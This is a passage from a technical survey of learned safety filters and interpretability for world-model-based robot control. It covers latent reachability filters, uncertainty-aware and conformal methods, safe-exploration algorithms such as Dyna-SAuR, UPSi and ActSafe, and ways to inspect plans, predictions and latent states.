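The first test used a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter worked from images and the car's heading, and wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe, compared with 1.1% for a learned filter with access to the exact state. From 250 starting states where the exact solution could keep the car safe, the image-based fallback avoided the obstacle in 240 and the learned fallback with access to the exact state did in 246.

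In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. A Dreamer policy with a penalty for falling blocks knocked at least one over in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. In one recorded sequence, the value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip and could no longer be kept from falling. The classifier detected the failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

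The hardware test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random motion, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a policy to imitate people who lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. With the seal removed, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. In three of those four, only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't hinder a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in one of 15 runs both with and without it.

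The researchers also replayed a motion known to cause spills. The filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a new tablecloth, but not from bags of Classic or Peanut M&M's. With the Classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill but too late to prevent it. The M&M's bags are stiffer, and the researchers suspect that the model recognised the bag but mispredicted how it would move.

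Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee for their system, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong. Even a perfect solution would be safe only with respect to the data used to train the model and the classifier. The filter can also prevent only failures that the model can predict, so the training data had to include sweets spilled on purpose. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) cites evidence that such filters fail when the latent state lacks the information relevant to safety. If the latent state omits a small obstacle, a classifier trained on that state afterwards cannot recover that information. Two alternatives are to include the safety labels in the world model's training or to train a separate encoder on them.

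The switch to the fallback is abrupt and can disrupt the task. A barrier function would intervene more smoothly, but Nakamura, Bishop and Man (2025) found in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* that value functions learned this way don't work as barrier functions. One reason is that reinforcement learning trains them only on the fallback policy's data, so they are inaccurate for the actions of the policy the filter should correct.

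### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A filter can also underestimate danger. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car with two forbidden regions, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the world model predicts what happens if the car drives into that region, the car teleports to a safe place in the prediction, so the filter detects no danger.

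Their solution is to count high uncertainty as a failure. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and its disagreement $u$ becomes part of the state. The margin function becomes

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling factor. Reachability then finds actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar situations. Unlike a rule that merely ends a rollout, this teaches the fallback to steer away before the model becomes unreliable. Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures in vision-based tasks in simulation and on a real arm, even though the training data covered few of the possible hazards.

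They set $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction on held-out recordings, which gives the guarantee

$$P\big(u < \epsilon \mid \text{the transition is familiar}\big) > 1 - \alpha$$

"Familiar" means that the transition comes from the same distribution as the training data. The guarantee limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar transition for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, which matters more for safety and can't be determined by calibrating on familiar data alone.

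Disagreement can also stay low when every member of the ensemble is wrong in the same way. Cao and Bansal showed this with a simulated car that moves 1.5 times as fast on a slippery patch as in the training data. Disagreement remained low across the state space, and the car collided under both the filter of Nakamura and colleagues and that of Seo and colleagues.

Cao and Bansal instead compare the latent state $\hat z_t$ that the model predicted with the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the new image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent errors into a radius $q$, and the filter uses the lowest value within that distance of the next prediction:

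$$\bar V = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z)$$

On the slippery patch, the errors grew, the radius widened, and the filter steered the car away in time. The researchers used calibration runs to set an upper limit on the radius, because a search too far from the prediction would include latent states with no physical meaning. Their theorem bounds, with a stated probability, the share of steps at which the error exceeds the radius, provided that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. That condition fails if the new runs include a slippery patch that the calibration runs lacked. The theorem also does not bound the probability of a collision.

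The method also works only if an error appears before the danger does. The error in the car's speed appeared as soon as it entered the patch, so the filter had time to react. The cart on the wet floor shows no error until it brakes.

### Safety from the filter and safety from learning

A robot can use a model-based filter even if it learns its policy without a model. Oh and colleagues added a filter to SAC, a model-free learner, and proved that the learner never causes a failure if the filter is perfect and every run starts in a viable state. They also proved that a learning algorithm that converges without the filter still converges with it, and that the resulting policy can achieve as much reward as the best safe policy.

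They tested two imperfect substitutes on a simulated car that had to reach a goal or follow a circle without hitting walls or pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback, and allowed the action if the car could come to a stop. It let through no violations over five repetitions of each task, with 100,000 steps for the goal and 150,000 for the circle. The other filter used a learned value function without simulating ahead. It let through some violations, but fewer than unfiltered SAC or a method that limits expected cost. With either filter, the car earned at least as much reward as with the unfiltered methods.

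The perfect record therefore belongs to a model-free policy whose actions passed through a filter that used a model to look ahead. That filter presumably used the benchmark's simulator, so its predictions could hardly be wrong. On a real robot, it would need a fitted or hand-written model and would be only as reliable as that model. With the cart's filter, a model-free policy would hit the wall at 0.25 m/s on the wet floor, just as a planner would.

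The other experiments also suggest that the filter or penalty provides most of the safety. The model-based learner that Zhou and colleagues ran without a filter was safe in none of its 200 runs, and plain MBPO failed more often than the version with a penalty. The filter for the Skittles bag protected policies learned by imitation and corrected a person controlling the arm by hand.

Model-based learning still helps, because engineers can reuse the model already fitted to the robot in the filter. But if the planner and the filter share a model that overestimates how well the robot brakes on some floor, the planner will tend to choose plans that rely on the error, and the filter will approve them. A separate model for the filter, fitted to other data or based on a deliberately low braking rate, is less likely to make the same mistake.

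### The wider claim about controllable AI

Some researchers want to apply the same principle to AI systems in general. Yann LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes machines that plan with a learned world model to minimise a cost. Engineers fix part of that cost, and training can't change it. He has since argued that guardrails in the cost would make such machines controllable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, also calls for a world model, but adds a precise safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. Steven Byrnes objected in 2023 that LeCun had not shown how to write a cost that reliably produces traits such as kindness. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail for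 strong proofs about it. The cart example supports Dickson's objection on a small scale, because the proof about its filter was correct but the model behind it didn't account for the wet floor. The example has little bearing on Byrnes's objection, because "don't hit the wall" is an unusually easy limit to write down.

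## Avoiding failures while the robot is still learning

A learned model is least accurate when learning begins, but the robot has to act to improve it. A safety filter that forbids every action with an uncertain result would keep a robot with no data from moving at all, while one that ignores the uncertainty would let the robot's first actions be guesses. *Safe exploration* means staying within the safety limits throughout learning as well as afterwards. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) considers this unrealistic without any prior knowledge of the system. Engineers therefore have to supply something at the start, such as recordings, a safe policy or a backup controller.

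### Growing the allowed region

The usual approach is to fit a first model to this prior knowledge and let the robot act only where the model is certain. The robot collects data near the edge of that region, and engineers refit the model. The region then grows, and the robot can try actions the filter blocked before.

Suppose the cart always has 0.30 m in which to stop. It has braked from speeds up to 0.5 m/s, at about 2.0 m/s², and an engineer assumes that the braking rate changes by at most 0.4 m/s² for every 0.1 m/s of speed. If $v_{\text{tested}}$ is the highest speed tested so far, the cart may drive at any speed $v$ for which

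$$\frac{v^2}{2\,b_{\text{low}}} \le 0.30, \qquad b_{\text{low}} = 2.0 - 4\,(v - v_{\text{tested}})$$

At first this allows 0.76 m/s. If the cart brakes from that speed and again measures 2.0 m/s², the limit rises to 0.91 m/s, and the same measurement at 0.91 m/s raises it to 1.00 m/s. Each stop was safe under the engineer's assumption before the cart tried it. The cart could have run these tests on an empty floor, but a walking robot has no equally safe place to test because it can fall anywhere.

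The assumption matters as much as the data. Suppose the brake overheats at 1.0 m/s and manages only 1.5 m/s² throughout the stop. The earlier tests didn't reveal this, and the cart hits the wall at 0.32 m/s. A more cautious engineer might allow for braking to change by 2 m/s² for every 0.1 m/s of speed, but the cart would need 11 test stops instead of two before it may drive at about 1.0 m/s.

Berkenkamp and colleagues applied this approach to learned dynamics models in 2017. They used a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity computed from the robot's state that must fall as the robot settles. If it falls under every model that fits the data, a robot that starts in the region below a certain value stays there. More data rule out some models, so this safe region can grow. As and colleagues object that the method assumes a simulator that can produce data from any state, so it doesn't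 suit a robot that learns only from its own trials. In 2018, Koller and colleagues combined Gaussian processes with model predictive control. Their planner looks for actions that keep the whole range of likely future states within the limits. As and colleagues consider such planners too computationally demanding to run in real time.

### Learning a filter inside the model

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, describe Dyna-SAuR, which learns both the policy and its safety filter. Engineers supply a definition of failure and some initial recordings. The algorithm then repeats five steps:

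1. Train a probabilistic ensemble of seven networks on all the data so far.
2. Train a filter in Infoprop rollouts, and count both a failure and a step outside the certain region as a loss.
3. Test the filter in further rollouts, and continue training until it no longer keeps the robot safe for longer.
4. Train the policy with the filter switched on, partly in the model and partly on the robot, which takes 40,000 steps in each round.
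5. Add the robot's new data to the recordings and return to step 1.

The filter has to work for any policy, so half of its training rollouts use the previous policy with added noise and the other half use pure noise. Many rollouts start from states shortly before an earlier failure, where the filter might still prevent it.

At each state, the filter divides the possible actions with a flat cut. Every motor command lies between −1 and 1, and the filter allows an action $a$ if

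$$w^\top a \ge b, \qquad w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1$$

The filter network outputs $u$, a list with one number per motor and a length $\|u\|_2$ between 0 and 1. The direction of $u$ sets the direction in which the filter cuts off commands, and its length sets how strict the cut is. With one motor, the length equals the share of commands that the filter rejects, so if commands range from −1 to 1, $u = 0.75$ leaves only those of 0.5 or more.

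If the policy proposes a forbidden action, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one. For example, in a robot with two motors, $u = (0.45, 0.60)$ gives $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0.7$. A proposal to leave both motors at zero, $a = (0, 0)$, fails the test because $w \cdot a = 0$ is less than $b$, so the filter replaces it with $(0.42, 0.56)$. In an earlier method, DH-RL, the network produced $w$ and $b$ directly. When Eisele and colleagues tried this in Dyna-SAuR, the network didn't learn a reliable filter.

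A single cut is sufficient when the dynamics are control-affine. It can't describe a case where the robot may swerve left or right around an obstacle but must not go straight, because any cut that allows both sides also allows the middle.

During its training, the filter earns a reward of 1 for every step that is both safe and certain. When the rollout leaves that region, it ends with a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for the discount factor of 0.99 that Eisele and colleagues used. A rollout that ends after $T$ safe steps therefore scores

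$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

The score is −100 for an immediate failure, about 0 for a failure after 69 steps, and close to 100 if the robot never fails. Eisele and colleagues show that the expected score gives a lower bound on the average time to failure, which is 138 steps for a score of 50. But an average can hide early failures, since the expected score is also 50 if one rollout in four fails immediately and the other three never fail. A small extra penalty on the length of $u$ discourages unnecessary rejections by the filter.

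### The results for CartPole and Walker

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated robots, with ten runs each. In CartPole, a cart must balance a pole and reach a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8. An attempt fails if the cart leaves the track or the pole tilts more than 24 degrees. The initial data came from a controller that kept the cart near the centre, so the certain region had to grow a long way before the cart could reach the goal. Dyna-SAuR had at most one failure per run. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps, so each round of 40,000 steps includes at least 80 attempts.

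Walker is a two-legged robot with 17 measured quantities and six motors. It fails if its height leaves a set range or its body tilts more than 52 degrees. On both CartPole and Walker, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than PPO-Lagrangian, DH-RL, and Infoprop's usual training method without a filter. PPO-Lagrangian limits only the expected number of failures. Dyna-SAuR earned the highest reward of the safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. The method without a filter earned more than Dyna-SAuR on both tasks.

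Eisele and colleagues also tested whether predictions inside the certain region were accurate. They compared predictions from the first five rounds' models with the simulator on two grids of CartPole states. Every prediction inside the region had an error below 0.01. Many predictions outside it were also accurate, so the region was conservative.

These failure counts leave out the initial data, which took 30,000 steps for CartPole and 4 million for Walker. At 50 steps a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot about 22 hours. Eisele and colleagues collected this data without safety constraints, adding noise to the controller's actions and replacing every second action with a random one. They gave the other methods the same number of steps before counting failures, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But it doesn't show that a robot can learn with almost no failures in total. Walker's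 initial data came from a partly trained policy, whose training had presumably involved many falls.

Dyna-SAuR also gives no rigorous guarantee, as Frauenknecht and colleagues acknowledge in their position paper. The filter is a neural network trained on a finite number of rollouts in a learned model, and both the filter and the model can be wrong.

### Methods with stronger guarantees

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a predictive safety filter that also uses a probabilistic ensemble. UPSi searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal that can begin an acceptable plan. The plan must keep the robot safe and in the certain region, and it must end in a set of states where a known controller can hold the robot indefinitely. UPSi measures certainty by the gain that Infoprop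 calculates. In the earlier braking-cart example, the gain was 0.8 at a familiar speed and 0.2 at an unfamiliar one, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow the first and forbid the second.

UPSi predicts a range of possible states for each step of the plan. For a single quantity, the half-width $r$ of the range grows as

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + r_{\text{noise}} + e_n$$

where $F$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch a small difference, $r_{\text{noise}}$ is the largest random disturbance in one step, and $e_n$ allows for the error of treating curved dynamics as straight. If $F$ is 1, $e_n$ is 0 and each step can disturb the cart's speed by 0.01 m/s, the range after 25 steps is 0.25 m/s either way. Independent random disturbances of that size would typically add up to only 0.05 m/s. The wide range is the price of covering the worst case.

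The ranges contain every possible outcome if, inside the certain region, the ensemble has no systematic error and doesn't understate the noise. The theory also requires limits on how sharply the dynamics can change. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues tested a simplified version. Exploration was substantially safer with it than with earlier neural-network filters, which often failed because they ignored epistemic uncertainty.

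ActSafe restricts whole policies instead of single actions. It starts with at least one policy whose expected total cost is known to be within a budget $d$. For each policy $\pi'$ in the safe set, it calculates $P(\pi')$, the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data. It then adds a new policy $\pi$ if

$$P(\pi') + D(\pi, \pi') \le d$$

where $D$ limits how much the cost can rise because of the differences between the two policies. With a budget of 0.10, a known policy at 0.04 lets in a new one at a distance of 0.05 but not one at 0.08. If more data bring the 0.04 down to 0.02, the second policy also qualifies.

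ActSafe spends a fixed number of episodes trying the safe policies whose outcomes its model is least certain about, then maximises the task reward. As and colleagues include the first stage because the best policy may lie outside the set initially known to be safe, and a learner that only maximises reward may never collect the data needed to reach it. They prove that, when the model is a Gaussian process, the robot stays within its safety limit with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy after a finite number of episodes.

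The rule behind the proof is extremely strict. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a cost of up to 1 per step, noise of 0.1, and dynamics in which a change in the action changes the next state by the same amount. To keep $D$ below 0.05, the formula then allows each action to differ by only about 0.0000005. A robot that followed this rule would hardly learn anything. As and colleagues also built a practical version on top of Dreamer, which had significantly fewer violations than other methods on simulated tasks with camera images.

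*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) requires the engineer to supply a simple backup controller and a set of states that the robot never leaves while that controller is in charge. Before each action, a Gaussian process predicts what would happen if the robot took the action and then handed over to the backup. If the predicted range of states stays safe and ends inside the set, the robot may take the action. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once.

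Each check may be wrong with a small probability, and these probabilities add up. If the probability is 0.0001 per step, an attempt of 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of only 90%. Goodall reports some violations early in training, before the Gaussian process was well calibrated, but none at the end of training in any of ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. The checks are also slow. In a cart-and-pole task with 1,000 recorded steps, looking 10 steps ahead took 1.1 seconds and looking 100 steps ahead took 6.5 seconds. A robot that acts 50 times a second has only 0.02 seconds per action.

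| Method | What engineers must supply | What it guarantees | How it scales | Failures that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | A definition of failure and initial recordings | Nothing formal | Handled six motors, with 4 million initial steps | At most one per run on CartPole; at least 100 times fewer than other methods on both tasks |
| UPSi | A safe initial controller and its data | Predicted ranges contain every outcome, if the model is unbiased and doesn't understate noise | Ensembles suit large datasets, but the tests used a simplified version | Substantially fewer than with earlier neural-network filters |
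| ActSafe | At least one safe policy | Expected cost stays within the budget, with high probability | The proof uses Gaussian processes; the practical version handles images | Significantly fewer than with other methods on image tasks |
| Recovery-based shielding | A backup controller and a set of states it can hold | A chosen probability of safety, once the model is calibrated | Expensive above about 20 measured quantities | None at the end of training, some early on |

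The results in the last column can't be ranked, because the four teams used different tasks and counted different things. For a robot with few measured quantities and a trusted backup controller, recovery-based shielding has the clearest guarantee, if the checks can run fast enough. For a walking robot, Dyna-SAuR has the most convincing results, but it requires a large existing set of recordings.

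### When the robot stops learning

With too little initial data, the region where the model is certain may contain no state in which the robot can remain. Every action then leads to failure or uncertainty, so the filter has no safe action to choose. The amount of data needed rises steeply with the number of motors. Testing ten settings of one motor takes ten trials, but testing every combination of ten settings on six motors takes a million. Eisele and colleagues needed so much data for Walker because the model had to be accurate for a large share of the possible actions in each state.

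Recordings of a careful controller don't solve the problem either, because the filter would allow little beyond that controller's usual actions. The random actions that Eisele and colleagues mixed in gave the model the varied data it needed, but on a real robot they might cause the failures the method is meant to prevent.

A filter can also be so cautious that it prevents learning. Blocked actions produce no data, so the model stays uncertain about them and the filter continues to block them. In an extreme case, Goodall's test with a simulated hopping robot, the filter intervened at every step, so the learned policy never controlled the robot. The robot stayed safe and earned exactly the 1,000 points available for staying upright for 1,000 steps. Goodall blames the backup controller, which could hold the robot only in a small set of states.

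As and colleagues warn that safety filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". A filter corrects dangerous actions but doesn't send the robot to the places where data would be most useful. Dyna-SAuR also subtracts the size of each correction from the policy's reward, which may teach the policy to stay away from the edge of the region where the model is certain. On Walker, Dyna-SAuR's performance soon stopped improving, and Eisele and colleagues list exploration in systems with many dimensions as a limitation. ActSafe addresses this with a separate exploration stage, but the robot doesn't practise its task during those episodes.

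### Failures that nobody defined

All these methods prevent only the failures that engineers have defined. Walker's definition of failure covers its height and tilt but not how hard its feet hit the ground. A real robot could damage its legs by stamping while its failure count stayed at zero.

The filter can cause such a failure. Suppose the cart carries an open tin of paint, and its only rule is not to hit the wall. A filter that interferes as little as possible lets the cart coast until the last moment and then brakes fully, which spills the paint. Treating uncertainty as a failure helps at first, because the cart avoids manoeuvres it hasn't tried. But once the data include a few spills that nobody labelled as failures, the model is less uncertain about hard braking, so the filter no longer avoids it.

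The world may also change during training. The theory behind UPSi assumes that the region where predictions are certain only grows. If the cart's brake wears out, predictions that were accurate become wrong, and the region should shrink. Engineers then have to discard old data or restrict the robot.

### Evidence from physical robots

The results for all four methods come from simulation, so they don't show how many failures a physical robot would have while learning. There is some evidence from hardware for simpler methods. Work cited by As and colleagues includes several real systems that safely improved their controllers, with little data, by trying new settings close to ones already known to be safe. Those controllers had only a few adjustable numbers. A standard PID controller, which reacts to the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change, has three, while Dyna-SAuR's filter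 network for Walker has about 72,000.

Predictive safety filters have also worked on hardware, but their models were typically equations written by engineers or Gaussian processes. The Mini Wheelbot learned with the same kind of ensemble and rollouts as Dyna-SAuR, but without a safety filter, so its training is not evidence about safe exploration.

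## Inspecting what the robot expects and why it acts

The cart with the paint tin kept to every limit it had, and the paint still ended up on the floor, because nobody had listed spilling as a failure. A person who saw the plan beforehand might have noticed the hard braking and stopped the cart. There are four different things that person could inspect:

- the *prediction*, which is the model's answer to what an action will lead to
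- the *plan*, which is the sequence of actions the robot has selected
- the *reason*, which is the set of costs and limits that made this plan beat the others
- the *internal workings*, which are the numbers inside the model that produce its predictions

A robot can make some of these visible without the others, so anyone who calls a robot interpretable should say which ones a person can see.

### Reading a plan log

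A planner that predicts measured quantities produces the first three in readable form. It has to compute them to choose an action, so recording them requires little more than storage.

Suppose the paint cart is 1.00 m from the wall, moves at 1.0 m/s and has an adjustable brake. Its planner gives one point for each centimetre travelled and subtracts $3b^2$ points for braking at $b$ m/s². Every plan must also stop at least 2 cm from the wall if the brake is only 80% as strong as expected, which is the lowest estimate in the cart's ensemble. A log of two candidate plans might look like this:

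| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Coast 0.65 s, brake at 2.0 m/s² | Coast 0.45 s, brake at 1.25 m/s² |
| Predicted gap to the wall | 10 cm | 15 cm |
| Predicted gap with the weakest brake | 3.75 cm | 5 cm |
| Margin above the 2 cm limit | 1.75 cm | 3 cm |
| Points for distance | 90 | 85 |
| Cost of braking | 12 | 4.7 |
| Total score | 78 | 80.3 |
| Result | Rejected | Chosen |

The gaps are predictions, and a person can check the chosen plan's gap with a tape measure after the run. Both plans respect the limit, so the limit didn't decide between them. Plan A is 5 points ahead on distance but 7.3 behind on braking, and plan B therefore wins by 2.3. An engineer can also find the braking weight $w$ at which the two plans would tie:

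$$90 - 4w = 85 - 1.5625\,w, \qquad w \approx 2.05$$

The cart would have chosen plan A and braked hard if the weight had been any lower. The log has no row for paint, and readers have to notice this on their own.

Real logs are harder to read. A planner that draws 400 action sequences in each of five rounds compares 2,000 plans per decision, and the second-best plan is usually almost identical to the best. The robot also replans at every step, so it never carries out most of the actions in the log. A more useful log would keep the chosen plan, the best plan that clearly differs from it, and the best plan that violated a limit.

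### Asking "what if"

With a model, an engineer can change one input and run the prediction again. If the wall were 2 cm nearer, plan A would leave a gap of 1.75 cm with the weakest brake and violate the limit, while plan B would leave 3 cm and still pass.

Changing the floor is harder because the cart's model was fitted on dry floors, so someone has to enter the effect of water by hand. If water cut the brake to 75% of its strength, both plans would leave a gap of 1.7 cm, and plan B would lose its larger margin. This comparison treats both plans as fixed, but the cart could brake harder on plan B once it detected the problem, while plan A already uses the full brake.

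*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of "what if" reasoning. The most basic is predicting the result of a candidate action. Another is comparing the predicted results of several actions, as in the plan log. A claim about how the world would really have responded to an action the robot didn't take requires explicit causal assumptions, which a model doesn't supply merely by accepting actions as input. Suppose the people who drove the cart braked gently on dry floors and hard on wet ones, and the model has no information about the floor. It could learn from their recordings that braking hard barely shortens the stop. This would fit the data, but the model's prediction for hard braking on a dry floor would be wrong.

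Video models have trouble predicting how a physical change to a scene affects motion. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tested nine models that generate video from a starting image. The test changed something physical in the scene and compared the resulting change in motion with a reference. The models rarely produced the right consequence, and some videos generated with and without the change were nearly identical when they should have differed. The models also altered motion that should have stayed the same. On a scale where 1 means complete overlap with the reference, the best scores for preserving that motion were about 0.25 to 0.30.

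Engineers can run low-effort checks before they rely on a video model's predictions. *World Models as Group Actions* (2026) proposes that a zero action should leave the scene unchanged, and that a movement followed by its reverse should lead back to the start. These checks suit a robot arm at rest better than a coasting cart, which keeps rolling without any command. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) uses a more direct test, comparing the path of the robot's hand in the generated video with its path when a simulator replays the same actions.

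### Wrong model or wrong objective

When a run goes badly, the saved prediction helps to locate the fault. Suppose the cart follows plan A on a wet floor and hits the wall, although the logged prediction was that it would stop 10 cm away. Either the model was wrong, or a sensor or the brake failed. Now suppose an engineer left the braking penalty out of the objective, and the cart follows plan A on a dry floor. It stops 10 cm from the wall, as predicted, but spills its paint. Since the prediction was right and the result was still bad, the fault lies in the objective.

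This reasoning covers only what the model predicts. The cart's model made no predictions about the paint, so a correct stopping distance doesn't show that it could have predicted the spill. Penalizing spills would require either a model that predicts them or penalizing a substitute, such as the braking rate.

If the prediction was right but a person would have preferred another plan, the engineer can run that plan through the same model. There are three possible results:

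1. The model predicts a wrong outcome for the preferred plan. The model needs more data there.
2. The model predicts the right outcome but gives the plan a lower score. The objective doesn't match what the person wants.
3. The model predicts the right outcome and gives the plan a higher score. The planner's search missed it.

To be sure of the first result, the engineer has to carry out the preferred plan, at least somewhere safe.

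People can also find a wrong objective before the robot acts on it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that trains a model of the environment and uses it to generate hypothetical behaviour for people to judge. Their judgements train a reward model, which a planner later uses as its objective. For the cart, a person could mark a predicted spill as bad without a real spill having to happen. The method still needs a model that can generate spills. The data for that model may come from exploring unsafe states, although recordings of past failures can replace some of that data.

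### Physically interpretable world models

A log in centimetres requires a model that predicts distances, and the latent state of an image-based world model has no entry for them. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define what would make such a model readable. In their description, an encoder turns an image into a latent state $z$, a function $\text{dyn}$ moves it forward by one time step, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. The model is *physically interpretable* if some mapping $v$ from latent to physical states satisfies

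$$v\big(\text{dyn}(z)\big) = \text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}\big(v(z)\big) \quad \text{for every } z$$

Here $v(z)$ is the smallest set of physical variables that fully describes the system, and $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the system's true law of motion. Predicting in the latent space and then converting the result to physical variables must give the same answer as converting first and then applying $\text{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$. The definition leaves out actions, so for a robot both dynamics functions would also need the action as an input.

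Suppose the cart's latent state is $z = (1.30, -0.70)$, and the mapping $v$ takes half the sum of the two components as the distance and half their difference as the speed, giving 0.30 m and 1.0 m/s. After 0.1 s of braking, the equations of motion give 0.21 m and 0.80 m/s. If the latent model predicts $(1.01, -0.59)$, the mapping gives the same values and the condition holds. If it predicts $(1.05, -0.59)$, the mapping gives 0.23 m and 0.82 m/s, and the condition fails because the distance is 2 cm too large and the speed is 0.02 m/s too high.

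In practice, engineers can only measure the gap, and only where they know the true motion, as in the test of Dreamer's latent rollouts against a simulator. The definition also doesn't limit how complicated $v$ may be. If $v$ is itself a large neural network, a person has to trust the translation as well as the model.

Peper and colleagues propose four principles for building models that come closer to the definition:

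1. Organise the latent state by function. A driving model might have one part for motion, one for interactions with other vehicles and one for the rest of the scene.
2. Make the latent state change when the meaning of the image changes, and only then. Brighter light shouldn't alter the part that represents position, but moving the vehicle should alter it in a predictable way.
3. Train with every available kind of label. These can be exact positions, ranges within which a position must lie, or just the requirement that motion is smooth.
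4. Generate the predicted image in separate parts, such as one per object, because several small decoders are easier to verify than one large one.

They tested each principle on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. All models had 64 latent numbers, and the baseline already tied the first few to physical variables. Separating the physical part of the latent state from the rest reduced errors in the predicted physical state over long horizons. Training on shifted images with matching shifts in the latent state helped with the lander but made less difference for the cart and pole. Estimating unlabelled velocities from positions improved predictions at every horizon.

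The fourth principle has the weakest results. Three small decoders needed 28% fewer parameters than a single one for the cart and pole, but the image error rose by about 80%. For the lander, they needed 78% fewer, but the structural similarity score fell from 0.87 to 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match. The comparison also favoured the small decoders, which received the exact physical state while the single decoder received ordinary latent numbers. Peper and colleagues mainly measured prediction error, and didn't test whether the smaller decoders were easier to verify or whether people understood any of the models better.

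### Parameters with names

Models built from mechanics, such as Lagrangian networks and fitted simulators, let an engineer check their masses and lengths as well as their predictions. An engineer can also check what a short equation implies for untested situations. For example, the equation $b = 1.8 + 0.5v$, fitted to the cart's three braking tests, implies a braking rate of 3.3 m/s² at a speed of 3 m/s. A mechanic could reject that without running the cart, because brakes don't usually get so much stronger with speed. The same error would be much harder to spot in a neural network.

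A named parameter can still have a misleading value, like the fitted friction coefficient that compensates for simplified contact equations. In a latent model that follows the principles of Peper and colleagues, a person can read the predicted position and speed but not the rule that connects them. They can therefore apply a limit to the predictions but can't check the rule as a mechanic would.

### Probing a network

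Researchers who have only an ordinary neural network can look for physical quantities with a *probe*. They record the network's internal numbers $z$ together with a known quantity such as the distance to the wall, then fit a simple formula

$$\hat d = w^\top z + c$$

If the formula predicts distance well on new recordings, the network's internal state contains the distance in an easily readable form. For the two-number latent state above, the formula would give the exact distance with $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $c = 0$.

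Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models of different designs trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores from both, and more flexible probes did only slightly better. When Zhang shifted the models' internal numbers along the directions the probes had found, the models' predictions changed accordingly. This indicates that the models use these numbers to make predictions, and is stronger evidence than a good probe fit alone. However, the games are much simpler than a robot's surroundings.

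A flexible probe can fit meaningless patterns, so *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) compares each probe's error with that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, which have no real connection to the inputs.

A good probe score also doesn't mean that a robot will plan well. On the navigation task TwoRoom, *LeWorldModel* (2026) found that probes recovered physical quantities from its model at least as well as from a rival called PLDM, yet PLDM planned better. *PhyLatent* (2026) likewise concludes that being able to decode the state is related to, but different from, being able to plan with it.

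Probes work on any neural network, including a model-free policy, so this kind of inspection isn't a special advantage of model-based learning. A world model adds predictions that researchers can use to test what they find.

### Robots without a plan to show

A Dyna-style policy produces no plan, but an engineer who keeps the model can run the policy in it to forecast the robot's behaviour. The forecast can warn of a collision, but it doesn't explain why the robot would act that way, because the policy never compared this sequence of actions with another. The critic can score two actions, but each score is a single number that combines the distance gained with the penalty for braking.

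Dreamer can turn its latent state back into an image, but the policy acts on the latent state and never receives that image. As an explanation of the robot's decision, the image may leave out something that influenced the action or include details that had no influence.

World action models, which generate actions and often video together, raise the same problem, and the video can make the misreading more convincing. A person who sees a video of the gripper closing round a cup may assume that this prediction led to the action. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption in two models whose action part can read the predicted future. While the models were generating an action, the researchers altered the latent form of the predicted images, either by mixing in up to 50% noise or by reversing the order of the two future steps.

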